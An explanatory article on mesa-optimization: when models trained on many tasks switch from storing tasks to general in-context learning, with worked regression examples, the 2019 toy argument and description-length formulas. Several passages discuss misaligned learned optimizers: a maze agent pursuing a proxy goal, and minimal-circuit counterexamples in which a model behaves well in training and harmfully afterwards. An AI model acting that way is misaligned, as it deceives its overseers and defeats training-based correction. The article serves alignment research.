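# When a trained model stops memorizing tasks and learns a general way to adapt: the threshold for mesa-optimization

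## Storing tasks, identifying tasks and learning new ones

Mesa-optimization occurs when a training process searching for a model that performs well finds one that is itself an optimizer. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues introduced the term in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) as a counterpart to "meta-optimization". *Meta* is Greek for "above", and they translate *mesa* as "below". Their strict definition requires the model to search internally for options that score well on an objective it represents. Some alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what their developers intend, also apply the term to trained models that learn from their input while running.

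Researchers have found it easiest to study how such learning emerges in models trained on many related tasks at once. Such a model can store each task separately. It can also learn one general procedure for working out a task from the data it is given, including a task that never occurred in training. In experiments with small networks, the general procedure tends to replace storage as the number of training tasks grows. The task diversity threshold is the number of training tasks above which this happens, for a given model and amount of training.

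A neural network computes its output from its input using a large set of numbers called weights, which are set by training. The usual training method, gradient descent, changes the weights in many small steps that reduce the loss, a measure of the network's error on the training data. In the vocabulary of mesa-optimization, this outer process is the base optimizer, and the loss or reward it works on is the base objective. The weights stay fixed after training, but the network often still gets better at a task when its input contains examples of that task, which is called in-context learning. For example, a language model given three English words with their French translations will usually translate a fourth.

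### Three ways to use the same examples

Much of the research uses the simple problem of fitting a straight line. Each output is the input multiplied by a fixed slope, plus a little random noise. The network receives a few input-output pairs, but not the slope, and has to predict the output for a new input.

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, set up the problem in a way that later studies adopted. They drew M rules at random from a bell curve centred on zero, then built every training sequence from one of those rules, with new inputs and noise. Each rule is a task, and the task diversity is M, the number of distinct tasks in the training data. Each rule had eight coefficients, whereas a line through the origin has only one, its slope. The network was a transformer, the architecture behind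 today's language models, and made its predictions with up to 16 examples in a sequence. Because the inputs and noise are always new, storing the M rules is useful but storing whole sequences is not.

Suppose, for example, that the inputs are one-dimensional, M is 4, and the training slopes were −1, −0.5, 0.5 and 2. The model is then given a context from a rule with slope 1.4, which was not used in training. The context pairs the input 1 with the output 1.5 and the input 2 with the output 2.7, and the next input is 3. Without noise, the correct output is 4.2.

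A network could ignore the examples and answer from a stored average. The four training slopes average 0.25, so it would predict 0.75. That is a poor answer here, but no predictor can do better on the training tasks before seeing an example. If M were 1, the stored slope would be all the network needed for training.

A network could instead use the examples to work out which of the four stored rules produced them. Slope 2 gives 2 and 4 where the context has 1.5 and 2.7, so its squared errors add up to 1.94. The total is 3.89 for slope 0.5 and far larger for the two negative slopes. Each rule then gets a weight proportional to exp(−S/2σ²), where S is its total squared error and σ² is the variance of the noise, 0.25 in the main experiments of Raventós and colleagues. With these numbers, slope 2 gets about 98% of the weight, the weighted average of the slopes is 1.97, and the prediction is 5.9.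 Because the true rule is not among the four, more examples would only shift the remaining weight onto slope 2, the nearest stored rule, and move the prediction towards 6.

The network could instead estimate the slope from the examples, without using the four training slopes. Ridge regression, a textbook method, fits a line to the data while pulling the estimate slightly towards zero, which makes sense when the rules come from a bell curve centred at zero. It multiplies each input by its output, adds up the products, and divides by the sum of the squared inputs plus σ². Here that is 6.9 divided by 5.25, or 1.31, and the prediction is 3.9. The estimate approaches 1.4 as examples accumulate.

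Estimation is less accurate than identification when the hidden rule *is* on the list. Suppose the slope is 2, and the inputs 1 and 2 have outputs 2.3 and 3.6. Identification settles on slope 2 almost at once and correctly predicts 6.0 for the input 3, while ridge regression predicts 5.4.

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) describe the same tradeoff for Markov chains, random processes in which the current state determines the probabilities of the next state. A network can recognize one of K stored chains from a shorter sequence than it would need to estimate the probabilities from scratch, but it has to store all K chains in its weights.

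### The memorizing and the generalizing predictor

Researchers compare real networks with idealized versions of identification and estimation. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) defines each ideal predictor by its prior, which includes the possible tasks and assigns each a probability before any data arrive. The memorizing predictor, the ideal version of identification, is the best predictor if every task is one of the training tasks. The generalizing predictor, the ideal version of estimation, is the best if tasks come from the whole family from which the experimenters drew the training tasks.

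For straight lines, the memorizing predictor is the weighted average of stored rules and the generalizing predictor is ridge regression. Other problems have their own pair of predictors. In one that Wurgaft and colleagues use, an urn holds balls of several types and the network must predict the next draw. The memorizing predictor weights each urn from training by how well it explains the draws so far. The generalizing predictor counts how often each type has been drawn and adds a small amount to each count, so that types not yet drawn keep some probability.

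The name "memorizing" can mislead, because this predictor memorizes a set of tasks but still adapts to its context at every step. Turnbull and Simon point out in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) that a predictor that treats every context as one of the known tasks, as this one does, has the lowest possible loss on the training tasks. A network that minimized its training loss perfectly would therefore never infer a new rule, and they call it "rather paradoxical" that networks do infer new rules.

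The size of the conflict depends on M and on the number of coefficients in each task. When each task is a single slope and M is a thousand, a new slope will nearly always be close to a stored one, so the two predictors give almost the same answers. With eight coefficients, a new task is much less likely to be close to any of a thousand stored ones. The memorizing predictor can then still do meaningfully better on the training tasks, and worse on new ones, at values of M where the difference would have vanished in one dimension.

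### In-context learning comes before general learning

A network that only picks from its stored tasks is already learning in context. In *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024) apply the term to any use of earlier material in a sequence that non-trivially improves later predictions. Their minimal case is a memory task, in which a network has to reproduce a piece of information after a delay. If the information is a list of numbers, the trained network can reproduce lists that never occurred in training. It has then learned a new list from its context, though hardly a new rule. Working out what a pronoun refers to also counts as in-context learning.

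Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, used a similarly broad measure for language models: how much lower the loss is on the 500th token of a text (a token is a word or a piece of one) than on the 50th. They were wary of the name "metalearning" because it implies that the model learns a new ability, when it may only be "locating" one it already has. In the line-fitting problem, locating means identifying which rule on the training list fits the examples. A network that does only this still makes smaller errors as examples arrive, so long as the rule is on the list. A falling error therefore doesn't show whether a model has gone beyond its training tasks, so an experimenter has to test it on rules that were absent from them.

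Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, classify models by how much they improve with examples and how well they work on tasks they have not seen before.

| Type of solution | Improves with examples? | Works on unseen tasks? | In the line-fitting problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task memorization | No | No | A stored slope, adequate only if training had a single rule |
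| Task identification | Yes | Only if they closely resemble training tasks | A choice among the M stored slopes |
| Zero-shot generalization | No | Yes | Impossible, since only the examples reveal the slope |
| General-purpose learning algorithm | Yes | Yes | An estimate of the slope from the examples |

Despite its name, the memorizing predictor belongs under task identification in this table, not task memorization. Kirsch and colleagues reserve the bottom row for learners that cope with significantly different tasks. They trained networks on scrambled pictures of handwritten digits and tested them on pictures of clothing. A model that performs ridge regression on lines whose slopes come from the same bell curve as the training slopes generalizes much more narrowly, so a model can stop relying on its list of training tasks and still be far from general-purpose.

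### Learners and optimizers

Estimating a new slope is learning in the everyday sense. Whether it is also optimization depends on the definition. Hubinger and colleagues use a demanding one, in which a system is an optimizer if it searches internally through a space of possible outputs, policies, plans or similar for elements that score high on an objective function it explicitly represents. Gradient descent qualifies because it searches through possible weights for those that improve the objective. A planning program that compares possible courses of action also qualifies. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it is not an optimizer because its designer did the searching. Image classifiers in general fail for the same reason, since the training process did the optimizing.

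A mesa-optimizer is a trained model that meets this definition, and its mesa-objective is the objective it uses in its own search. The term "mesa-optimizer" refers to the whole network, and Hubinger and colleagues warn against picturing a smaller agent that has emerged inside it.

Hubinger and colleagues define a mesa-optimizer by how it works inside, so its behaviour is at most a clue. A network that tried many slopes and kept the one with the smallest error would fit the definition. If another network computed the same slope with a fixed formula, it would make identical predictions, but the case for calling it a mesa-optimizer would be much weaker, and researchers disagree about such cases. A table that learns the correct output for every input separately is easier to judge. Hubinger and colleagues write that it can never be a mesa-optimizer.

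Alignment researchers care about the switch from storage to general learning for two reasons. First, a general learner's behaviour is harder to predict. A model that selects among stored tasks can select the wrong one, but it is limited to the tasks it learned in training. The training tasks constrain a general learner much less, because what it does depends on its input. Olsson and colleagues observe that in-context learning makes behaviour after a long context harder to anticipate, and that a model's behaviour can in a sense change during use without further training. They add that even a merely "located" behaviour may appear where nobody wants it. Second, a model that is an optimizer in the strict sense may pursue the wrong objective. Training selects a model by its results on the training data, so a mesa-objective has to agree with the base objective only on that data. Hubinger and colleagues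 imagine an agent trained in mazes where every door is red. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things earn the same reward in those mazes, but not in mazes with blue doors. Making the two objectives agree is the problem of inner alignment. Both papers treated the danger as a future one. Hubinger and colleagues held in 2019 that the systems of the day produced no dangerous mesa-optimizers, and Olsson and colleagues reported in 2022 that they had observed no evidence of any.

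The question of when a trained model stops memorizing tasks and learns a general way to adapt contains four questions, and answering one does not answer the others.

- Which solution is simpler? A list of rules gets longer with every rule, while a procedure for estimating rules stays the same size however many there are. The usual measure is description length, the number of bits needed to write a solution down.
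- Which solution does training reach, and does the model keep it? Turnbull and Simon found that kernel machines, a class of simple learning models, start from the stored average, come close to the general estimate, and with enough data move on to the memorized list. When a model first generalizes to new tasks and then loses the ability in this way, the phenomenon is transient generalization.
- How can an observer tell the solutions apart? Identification and estimation may give nearly the same predictions on training tasks, and two different internal mechanisms may give the same predictions everywhere.
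- Is the general solution an optimizer? A network may handle rules that it has never met without searching for anything.

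## The 2019 argument that diverse tasks favour an internal optimizer

The idea that diverse tasks favour a general procedure predates the experiments on small transformers. *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, a blog-post version of one part of the 2019 paper by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, gave two arguments for it, and readers of the post disputed both. One argument compares optimization during training with optimization while the model runs, and the other compares the lengths of different solutions. Hubinger and colleagues ran no experiments because they expected mesa-optimization mainly in systems more advanced than those of the time.

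### Optimizing in training or at run time

Suppose a system could follow any of 1,024 policies (rules for choosing actions) and only one of them works. Finding it means halving the set of candidates ten times, which is ten bits of optimization power. Hubinger and colleagues hypothesize that any level of performance requires some minimum number of bits. Training can supply these bits in advance by tuning the weights, and the trained model can supply some itself by selecting among actions in a particular situation.

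Whether fixed rules work better than selecting among options at run time depends on the task. Simple rules are enough for perfect play at tic-tac-toe, so a model gains nothing from selecting at run time. In a varied environment, most situations are new, and rules fixed in advance have to work in all of them. Hubinger and colleagues draw an analogy to evolution, which directly tuned the fairly simple responses of plants but also produced animals with nervous systems, which can work out what to do in their current situation.

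Their toy model makes this precise. An environment consists of N instances, and training supplies P bits of optimization power in total. An instance could be a task in the sense used so far, or a single situation such as one maze. A model with an internal optimizer adds x bits of its own in each instance. Producing such a model uses up f(x) of the P bits and leaves P − f(x) for tuning the policy directly. That remainder is spread over all N instances, so each one receives

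(P − f(x))/N + x bits.

The first term shrinks as N grows, but the second does not, because the model applies all of its run-time optimization to the instance it is handling. If P stays fixed while N grows without limit, the sum approaches x, so a model with no internal optimizer gets almost no optimization per instance.

The result depends on several assumptions, some of which appear only in footnotes:

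- P is roughly proportional to the number of training steps.
- Every instance needs a completely distinct policy, so tuning for one is no help with another.
- The cost f(x) does not depend on N, on the grounds that an optimization algorithm looks much the same in any environment.
- There is a maximum x, because the model has limited computing power at run time.
- The cost f(x) cannot exceed P.
- Bits from training and bits from run time add up, and training arrives at the x that gives the worst-served instance the most.

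Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that N is vague. For example, it is unclear whether N is larger for an environment with the same broad features everywhere but random details, or for one with two very different kinds of situation. They address this by varying diversity at only one level and holding it constant at all the others.

### A worked threshold

Hubinger and colleagues describe a tendency and do not derive a threshold, but one follows once f(x) has a definite form. The form and numbers here are invented for illustration. Suppose an internal optimizer requires a fixed F bits, plus c bits for each bit it supplies at run time. Then f(0) = 0, and f(x) = F + cx for 0 < x ≤ x_max.

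Without an internal optimizer, each instance receives P/N bits. With one, it receives (P − F − cx)/N + x. The second amount is larger when x exceeds (F + cx)/N, which is the same as

N > c + F/x.

A larger x spreads the fixed F bits over more run-time bits, so the requirement is easiest to meet at x_max. The optimizer is therefore favoured when N exceeds c + F/x_max. If F is 1,000, c is 10 and x_max is 20, the threshold is 10 + 50 = 60 instances. The full optimizer takes 1,200 bits, and with P = 6,000 the totals are as follows.

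| Instances (N) | Bits per instance without an optimizer | Bits per instance with one |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 200 | 160 + 20 = 180 |
| 60 | 100 | 80 + 20 = 100 |
| 120 | 50 | 40 + 20 = 60 |

P does not appear in the threshold because extra training adds the same amount to both columns. It matters only if training is too short to produce the full optimizer. With P = 1,100, for example, training could produce at most an optimizer supplying 10 bits, and the threshold would rise to 110.

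In this example the best x jumps from 0 to 20 as N passes 60 because of the assumed shape of f. If the cost were x² instead, the best x would be N/2, rising smoothly to the maximum of 20 at N = 40. Diversity can thus favour optimization at run time without a sudden switch.

The toy model also leaves out the work of choosing among stored policies. A network with 60 of them has to recognize which of the 60 instances it is in, and this alone takes about 5.9 bits at run time. The x in the formula doesn't distinguish this recognition from learning a new task, so a large x is not by itself evidence of a general learner.

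### When one maze is enough

The second argument is about compression, and it doesn't need many instances. Training methods tend to favour simpler solutions, and some tasks require very complicated behaviour. A model that contains a method for finding good behaviour can be much shorter than one that contains the behaviour itself.

Hubinger and colleagues use the example of a single long maze. The model sees the maze and must output a path from start to finish. It could memorize the route, but storing 10,000 unpredictable left-or-right turns takes 10,000 bits. A program that finds a path through any maze stays the same length however long the maze is. If that program takes 2,000 bits (again an invented figure), a training process that strongly favours short solutions would select it, producing a model that can solve every maze after training on one.

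Board games have the same structure on a larger scale. Chess has an enormous number of positions, but one strategy, searching ahead using rules of thumb, works well in all of them. Random noise has no such structure, so a classifier trained on it can hardly be compressed, and the argument gives no reason to expect an optimizer there.

The argument's relevance to neural networks depends on how strongly training favours short solutions. Developers sometimes encourage this by adding an explicit penalty on complexity or making parts of a network share weights. Networks also tend to fit simple functions without any penalty, and a network's size limits how much it can store. Evolution has a further constraint, which Hubinger and colleagues call an information funnel, because it selects DNA that has to specify a whole brain indirectly. Gradient descent has no equivalent constraint because it sets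 each weight directly. Researchers have since measured whether general solutions are shorter in trained networks.

The shortest solution may be general without being an optimizer. A program that explores paths until one reaches the exit fits the strict definition of an optimizer fairly well. But a program could also find a route by following the right-hand wall, which works in any maze whose walls are all connected to the outer boundary. This program is at least as short and compares no alternatives. The maze example is therefore a stronger argument for general solutions than for mesa-optimizers.

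### What works against an internal optimizer

The stored route through the maze is long to write down but quick to follow, while the path-finding program may explore many dead ends. A penalty on running time therefore favours working out the answers during training and storing them. Hubinger and colleagues hypothesize that penalizing description length makes mesa-optimizers more likely and penalizing time makes them less likely. An ordinary feed-forward network has a fixed time limit rather than a penalty, since it performs the same number of steps on every input, and a search inside it takes up layers that could have been used for something else.

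A time penalty may also make a model less safe. Hubinger and colleagues argue in the full paper that if a mesa-optimizer arises anyway, the penalty could push it towards a proxy for the base objective. Pursuing something that usually goes along with the base objective takes less computation than working out from scratch what serves it.

Training also has to be able to reach the optimizer, a condition Hubinger and colleagues call reachability. Gradient descent takes small steps, so it may never find an excellent solution if all the nearby ones are poor. This is a particular problem for search because much of the machinery may have to be in place before any of it helps. In the worked example at N = 120, the finished optimizer gives each instance 60 bits instead of 50. But after training has put in the fixed 1,000 bits and before the first run-time bit arrives, each instance has only 41.7. The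 formula compares only finished models, so experiments are needed to find out how training would get past this drop.

Memory also affects how long a network can search. A recurrent network can save intermediate results and continue from them at the next step, whereas a network that must finish all its computation before each output has little room for a long search. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect mesa-optimizers to be more likely in systems that keep a state, and more generally in architectures that can express a wide range of algorithms.

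Developers can reduce the benefit of an internal optimizer by hand-coding a search algorithm into the system, as in chess programs, which leaves less for a learned one to add. They can also restrict the range of tasks, for example by building many narrow services instead of one general system. When a reader asked how built-in search would help if the danger is a wrong objective, the reply was that it might prevent mesa-optimization altogether. It would not improve a mesa-optimizer's objective.

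### Do instances need distinct policies?

Diversity matters in the toy model because of the division by N, which depends on instances having nothing in common. A commenter on the post by Hubinger and colleagues objected that pre-training seems to work the other way round. Developers train a model on a broad range of data so that it can then learn specific tasks from little data, and this shared training is more useful the more tasks they have in mind. The commenter's example was GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, which did well at many tasks with a single policy of predicting text.

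Even a small amount of sharing can change the result. Suppose that 2% of the bits from training help every instance and the other 98% are split among the N instances. The full optimizer in the worked example uses 1,200 bits, of which 24 would otherwise have helped every instance. The optimizer supplies only 20 bits to each instance, so it is never worthwhile, however many instances there are.

The original result holds again if the shared work runs out, which could happen because there may be only a limited number of bits of useful general knowledge about an environment. If training is long enough to supply all of them with or without an internal optimizer, whatever is left still has to be divided among the instances, and the threshold returns to 60. The result therefore depends on whether the common structure is exhausted before the training budget is. GPT-2 is not clear evidence either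 way, because its one policy may include learning from the context, which the toy model would count as part of x.

### Do the bits add up?

The unit of measurement for P is also open to question. A reader asked how many times gradient descent halves the search space, and a reply suggested calculating this from the fraction of all possible weight settings with a loss at least as low as the one training reached. If one setting in 1,024 does as well, that is ten halvings, or ten bits. But weights are continuous and unbounded, so the fraction is undefined without a probability distribution over them, and the number of bits depends on which distribution is chosen. P measured this way also need not grow in proportion to training steps, since many late steps may hardly change the loss.

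The two kinds of bits can also be added only if the model searches among the actions that training has left. Suppose training has ruled out three quarters of the candidate actions, which is two bits, and the model then picks the best of eight, which is three. The total is five bits if all eight come from the remaining quarter, but only three if the model draws them from the full set, because it then repeats work that training has already done.

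A commenter made a similar point against the assumption that f(x) is the same in every environment. To avoid repeating work, the internal optimizer has to contain knowledge of the environment gained in training, which differs from one environment to another. For example, finding the longest route through a network of one-way roads is very hard in general but easy if the network has no loops, and a search program benefits only if it uses that fact.

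Hubinger and colleagues agreed that f(x) can't be completely independent of the environment, but they suspected that environments differ much more in how much optimization they need than in how hard it is to produce an optimizer. The commenter had the opposite intuition "quite strongly". The disagreement matters because if the fixed term in the worked example rose by 20 bits or more with each added instance, the threshold would rise at least as fast as N, and N would never pass it.

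### Could heuristics be enough?

In 2019 the best programs for chess, Go and shogi combined a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search, a hand-written algorithm that explores possible continuations. Hubinger and colleagues took this as a sign that tuning alone does not scale to such games. They thought a network trained to play chess well without built-in search would plausibly have to learn something like tree search itself.

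One commenter disagreed, arguing that with enough capacity and training, a very large collection of learned heuristics could play chess well, and that in the limit a network could store the right move for every position. Hubinger and colleagues responded to the last point with a footnote restricting their claim to reasonable computational limits. The two sides also discussed AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go. One participant replied that without tree search it played chess at about International Master level, which is very strong but not superhuman, and that nobody knew how much searching the network did internally.

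The commenter also doubted that success at board games would carry over. AlphaZero has the exact rules of the game and can work out the consequences of any move. A learned search would need accurate information about which options are available, what each leads to and how good the result is, and any of this could be wrong. The systems that played the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II at the time did not use AlphaZero's method, and seemed to get most of their skill from training.

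Another reader replied with a game designed to defeat heuristics. Two players take turns adding the letter A or B to a string, and each turn ends by replacing the string with its SHA-256 hash, a scrambled code. After ten turns, the first player wins if the first bit of the final hash is 1. Looking ahead works because there are only 1,024 ways to play the game, but heuristics fail because the hashes have no usable pattern.

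If the game always begins with an empty string, however, a player can face only 1,023 different positions, and a network could memorize the right move in each. The reader also suggested a one-player version that begins with a random string, for which a table of moves would be impossibly large. So the same game can favour storage or search depending on the number of instances, as the toy model predicts.

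The first commenter then limited the claim about heuristics to "realistic" tasks, but admitted having no definition of them. More broadly, the commenter thought that people and meta-learned systems learn quite well without doing much that could be called search. Training might therefore produce models that adapt to new situations without optimizing a separate objective. If that is right, a diverse environment could favour a large x without favouring a mesa-optimizer in the strict sense.

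### Minimal circuits

The hypothesis about time penalties led Hubinger and colleagues to a more precise conjecture, which they called speculative. They proposed that neither the smallest nor the shallowest Boolean circuit that solves a problem can be a mesa-optimizer. A Boolean circuit is a network of simple logic gates without loops. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest chain of gates from input to output. The reasoning is that a circuit that searches for an answer does extra work, and a smaller circuit could go straight to the answer.

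Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, had earlier asked the related question of whether the smallest circuit for a problem could contain a harmful optimizer, an agent that performs well only because doing so serves its own ends. His intuition was that it could not, because such an agent has to work out whether it should perform well, and a smaller circuit could skip that step.

Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, proposed a counterexample in which the task itself involves an agent. A circuit has to predict an opponent's moves in a series of games. To predict a capable opponent, it may have to reproduce the opponent's reasoning, so even the smallest circuit would contain an adversary. In Kosoy's example, the opponent also knows that the later games will differ from the training games. During training, the opponent could imitate a different agent, chosen so that the best response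 to that agent is easy to exploit later. The circuit would predict well in training, but a player relying on it would lose the later games.

Hubinger (2019), in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, gave a counterexample based on learning. Given a large collection of tasks of the form "classify this image according to this training data", the fastest way to solve them may be to train a model on the data supplied. Hubinger combines the collection into one task, whose starting state determines which of the original problems the circuit must solve. The smallest circuit for the combined task is the same as the smallest for the collection, and it searches for a model each time it runs. Although the circuit is as small as possible, its search need not favour the smallest models. If it ever finds a model that behaves well on the data supplied and harmfully elsewhere, the smallest circuit will behave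 harmfully too.

This conclusion assumes that the smallest circuit searches over models and that the search goes wrong on at least one task. A commenter noticed that the formal proof uses neither the assumption about search nor any property of deception. It shows only that if the smallest circuit for a set of tasks has some property on one of them, then some single task has a smallest circuit with that property. It is therefore a weak reply to the 2019 conjecture, because the conjecture is that smallest circuits do not search.

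Hubinger expects the smallest circuits to search because of another threshold in the number of tasks. A lookup table would probably be the smallest circuit at first. But it grows with every problem added, while a learning algorithm needs a roughly constant amount of computation per problem, so beyond some finite number of problems the table should be larger. A critic replied that a circuit could instead identify the task and then apply a good ready-made policy for it. People use machine learning because they don't know how to write down a direct solution, but choosing the smallest of all possible circuits doesn't require anyone to know one.

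Hubinger answered with the example of finding the lowest point of an arbitrary convex, or bowl-shaped, function. There are infinitely many such functions, and it would be surprising if anything were faster than a method like gradient descent. Even for a large finite set, finding the right entry in a lookup table takes computation. The critic accepted that a table would do worse in the infinite case, but still expected the fastest solution to be a set of very good heuristics rather than a learning algorithm.

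## When the general procedure is the shorter description

The 2019 compression argument of Hubinger and colleagues also applies to a model trained on many tasks. Beyond some number of tasks, a general procedure has a shorter description than a stored list of the tasks, but the list still predicts the training tasks better. The balance between simplicity and accuracy then depends on the number of tasks and the amount of training data.

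### Counting the bits

In the line-fitting problem with eight coefficients per task, a memorizing predictor must store eight numbers for every training task, plus instructions for comparing the tasks with the examples in the context. Ridge regression needs only instructions, which stay the same regardless of the number of training tasks.

The stored numbers need only limited precision, because a finite amount of data cannot distinguish values that are very close together. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard result for well-behaved statistical models, which is that each parameter takes about half of log₂ n bits, up to a constant, where n is the number of data points. If each task has supplied 65,536 examples, that is 8 bits per coefficient, or 64 bits for a task's eight coefficients.

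A list of the training tasks improves predictions on them because it rules out nearly every other task. A predictor with a list of 1,024 tasks needs at most ten bits of information to identify the current one, however many coefficients each task has. Without the list, it has to estimate every coefficient from the examples. Gibson and colleagues found that, with 128 stored Markov chains, the best storing predictor came close to its final accuracy after about 100 states, while the general predictor needed about 10,000 to reach comparable accuracy.

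Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) note in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* that this advantage shrinks as the list gets longer but never disappears while the number of tasks is finite.

The minimum description length principle measures both a model's simplicity and its accuracy in bits. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025) explains it with a sender, Alice, who sends a receiver, Bob, a model and then the data, encoded using that model. The best model is the one that makes the whole message shortest. An outcome to which the model gave probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so accurate predictions shorten the second part of the message.

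Suppose, using invented numbers, that the list takes 8,000 bits of instructions plus 64 bits for each of M tasks, and the general procedure takes 20,000 bits. The two are equally long at about M = 188. Above that, the list is longer, and its better predictions make up for the extra length only if there is enough training data.

| Training tasks (M) | Length of the list (bits) | Extra length over the general procedure | Bits the list saves per sequence | Sequences needed to make up the difference |
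|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14,400 | None (5,600 shorter) | Any | None |
| 1,000 | 72,000 | 52,000 | 0.5 | 104,000 |
| 16,384 | 1,056,576 | 1,036,576 | 0.05 | About 20.7 million |

With 100 tasks, the list is shorter and more accurate, so the general procedure has no advantage. With 1,000 tasks, the general procedure gives the shorter message up to 104,000 sequences, and the list gives the shorter one beyond that. Going from 1,000 to 16,384 tasks multiplies the number of sequences needed to favor the list by about 200, because the list gets longer and saves less on each sequence.

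### A formula for the switch

Wurgaft and colleagues used the same tradeoff to predict the behaviour of transformers during training. They treat training as if it were Bayesian inference with two hypotheses, the memorizing predictor and the generalizing predictor. Each starts with a prior probability that falls as its complexity rises, and training then shifts probability towards the one with the lower loss. The balance between them is

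η = γN^(1−α)ΔL(D) − ΔK(D)^β

where:

- η is the natural logarithm of the odds in favour of the memorizing predictor. At zero the two have equal weight.
- N is the number of training steps.
- D is the number of training tasks, written M in the example above.
- ΔL(D) is the generalizing predictor's average loss on the training tasks minus the memorizing predictor's.
- α describes diminishing returns to training. Wurgaft and colleagues assume that the loss approaches its final value in proportion to 1/N^α. As a result, evidence accumulates as N^(1−α), more slowly than the number of steps.
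- γ is a constant that sets how much evidence a given amount of training provides. It depends on the network's initial loss and on training settings such as batch size.
- ΔK(D)^β is the complexity penalty. It is shorthand for ln 2 × (K_mem^β − K_gen^β), where K_mem and K_gen are the lengths in bits of the shortest programs for the memorizing and generalizing predictors.
- β describes how steeply the penalty rises with program length in a transformer.

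The weight on the memorizing predictor is 1/(1 + e^(−η)), and the generalizing predictor gets the rest. The model predicts the transformer's output as the weighted average of the two. An η of 2 puts 88% of the weight on the memorizing predictor, and an η of −2 puts 12% on it.

Setting η to zero gives the crossover time, the number of steps at which the two predictors have equal weight:

N*(D) = [ΔK(D)^β / (γΔL(D))]^(1/(1−α))

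With α = 0 and β = γ = 1, this is the division in the table, and 1,000 tasks again give 104,000. With α and β both at 0.5 (also invented values), the crossover comes at about 64,000 for 1,000 tasks and about 314 million for 16,384, so about 16 times as many tasks take almost 5,000 times as long. Wurgaft and colleagues predict faster-than-proportional growth like this, and note that the crossover time can approach infinity as the two predictors' losses become nearly equal. Researchers disagree about whether generalization lasts in that case.

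### How well the formula fits

Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on urn draws, line fitting and classification. In the classification problem, each task is an item, represented by random numbers, with a label of 0 or 1. The network receives a series of noisy items with their labels, then another noisy version of one of them without its label. The memorizing predictor looks the item up in a stored table and ignores the context. The generalizing predictor copies the label of the most similar items in the context.

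To use the formula, Wurgaft and colleagues needed the length of the shortest program for each predictor, its Kolmogorov complexity. No algorithm can compute this in general, because some candidate programs run forever and there is no general way to tell which. They therefore used file compression to get an upper estimate. For each predictor, they bundled its Python code, without comments, with any numbers it needs, such as the table of urns. They ran four standard compression programs on the bundle and used the smallest result. They left out software libraries such as PyTorch, which both predictors use.

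The experiments used small transformers trained on between 4 and 4,096 tasks, mostly for 100,000 steps. Varying the context length, the number of dimensions per task and the width of the network gave 72 maps of behaviour across N and D. For each map, only α, β and γ were fitted, using 80% of the combinations of N and D. The other 20% were kept for checking.

The formula's predictions were close to the transformers' outputs, with a mean R² (the share of variation that the predictions account for) of 0.97 in regression, a mean agreement of 0.92 in classification, and a mean rank correlation of 0.97 for urns. These figures are high partly because the two predictors often give similar answers, in which case any mixture of them would fit. A stricter test compares the formula's weight on the memorizing predictor with relative distance, a measure of which predictor the transformer's outputs are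 closer to. The correlations were 0.98 to 0.99, although Wurgaft and colleagues had not fitted the formula to that measure. An earlier method fitted a separate weight for every combination of N and D, and would have needed over 900 parameters for many of these maps.

Removing any of the three parameters made the fit worse. Without β, the formula penalized complexity far too heavily, and without α, it predicted memorization much too early. Dividing the difference in file size by the saving per sequence, as in the table, would therefore give the wrong crossover times for these transformers.

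Wurgaft and colleagues also varied the width of the feed-forward layers, which process each position in the sequence separately. Wider networks memorized more, and the fitted β fell exponentially with width. The researchers suggest that the penalty on complexity may be weaker in larger models. But the file sizes are the same for every network, so any effect of width has to appear in the fitted parameters. The fit therefore doesn't explain why the penalty changes.

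The model has limits even in these small experiments. It applies only after some initial training, since an untrained network resembles neither predictor, and Wurgaft and colleagues tested it only on sequences from the training tasks. File size also failed as a measure of complexity in three of the classification conditions. With few items, the two bundles were about the same size, but the transformers behaved very much like the memorizing predictor, as if a short table were much simpler than copying from the context. In those conditions, Wurgaft and colleagues multiplied the size of the generalizing predictor's code by five. This gave a good fit, though the formula still underweighted memorization for some small numbers of tasks.

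The correction shows why an additive constant matters near a threshold. Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language only up to such a constant, which is negligible for very long descriptions. In the illustrative example, though, adding 6,400 bits to the general procedure moves the point of equal length from about 188 tasks to about 288. The list still grows by 64 bits per task, so the argument that a threshold exists is stronger than any estimate of its location from file sizes.

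### Measuring complexity inside the network

Carroll and colleagues measured the complexity of the trained network itself, using the shape of its loss landscape, which is the loss as a function of all the weights. Near a good solution, some changes to the weights raise the loss and others hardly affect it. If many nearby settings work almost equally well, the solution is simple in the sense that its weights can be specified with little precision.

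The local learning coefficient, λ, measures this. The volume of nearby weight settings with an excess loss below ε shrinks roughly as ε^λ, so halving ε takes about λ more bits of precision. For a bowl-shaped minimum with two weights, λ is 1, but it falls to ½ if one of the weights has no effect.

Urdshals and colleagues linked this measure, λ, closely to description length by proving that there is a two-part code whose excess over the ideal code length grows as λ log n, where n is the number of data points. They also compared λ with compressibility in Pythia language models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. They rounded each model's weights more and more coarsely until its loss had risen by a set amount. Over much of training, the number of distinct values the weights needed rose linearly with the estimated λ (R² = 0.98). This is good evidence that the estimates track how much information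 the weights hold, although the estimates are sensitive to the settings of the estimation method.

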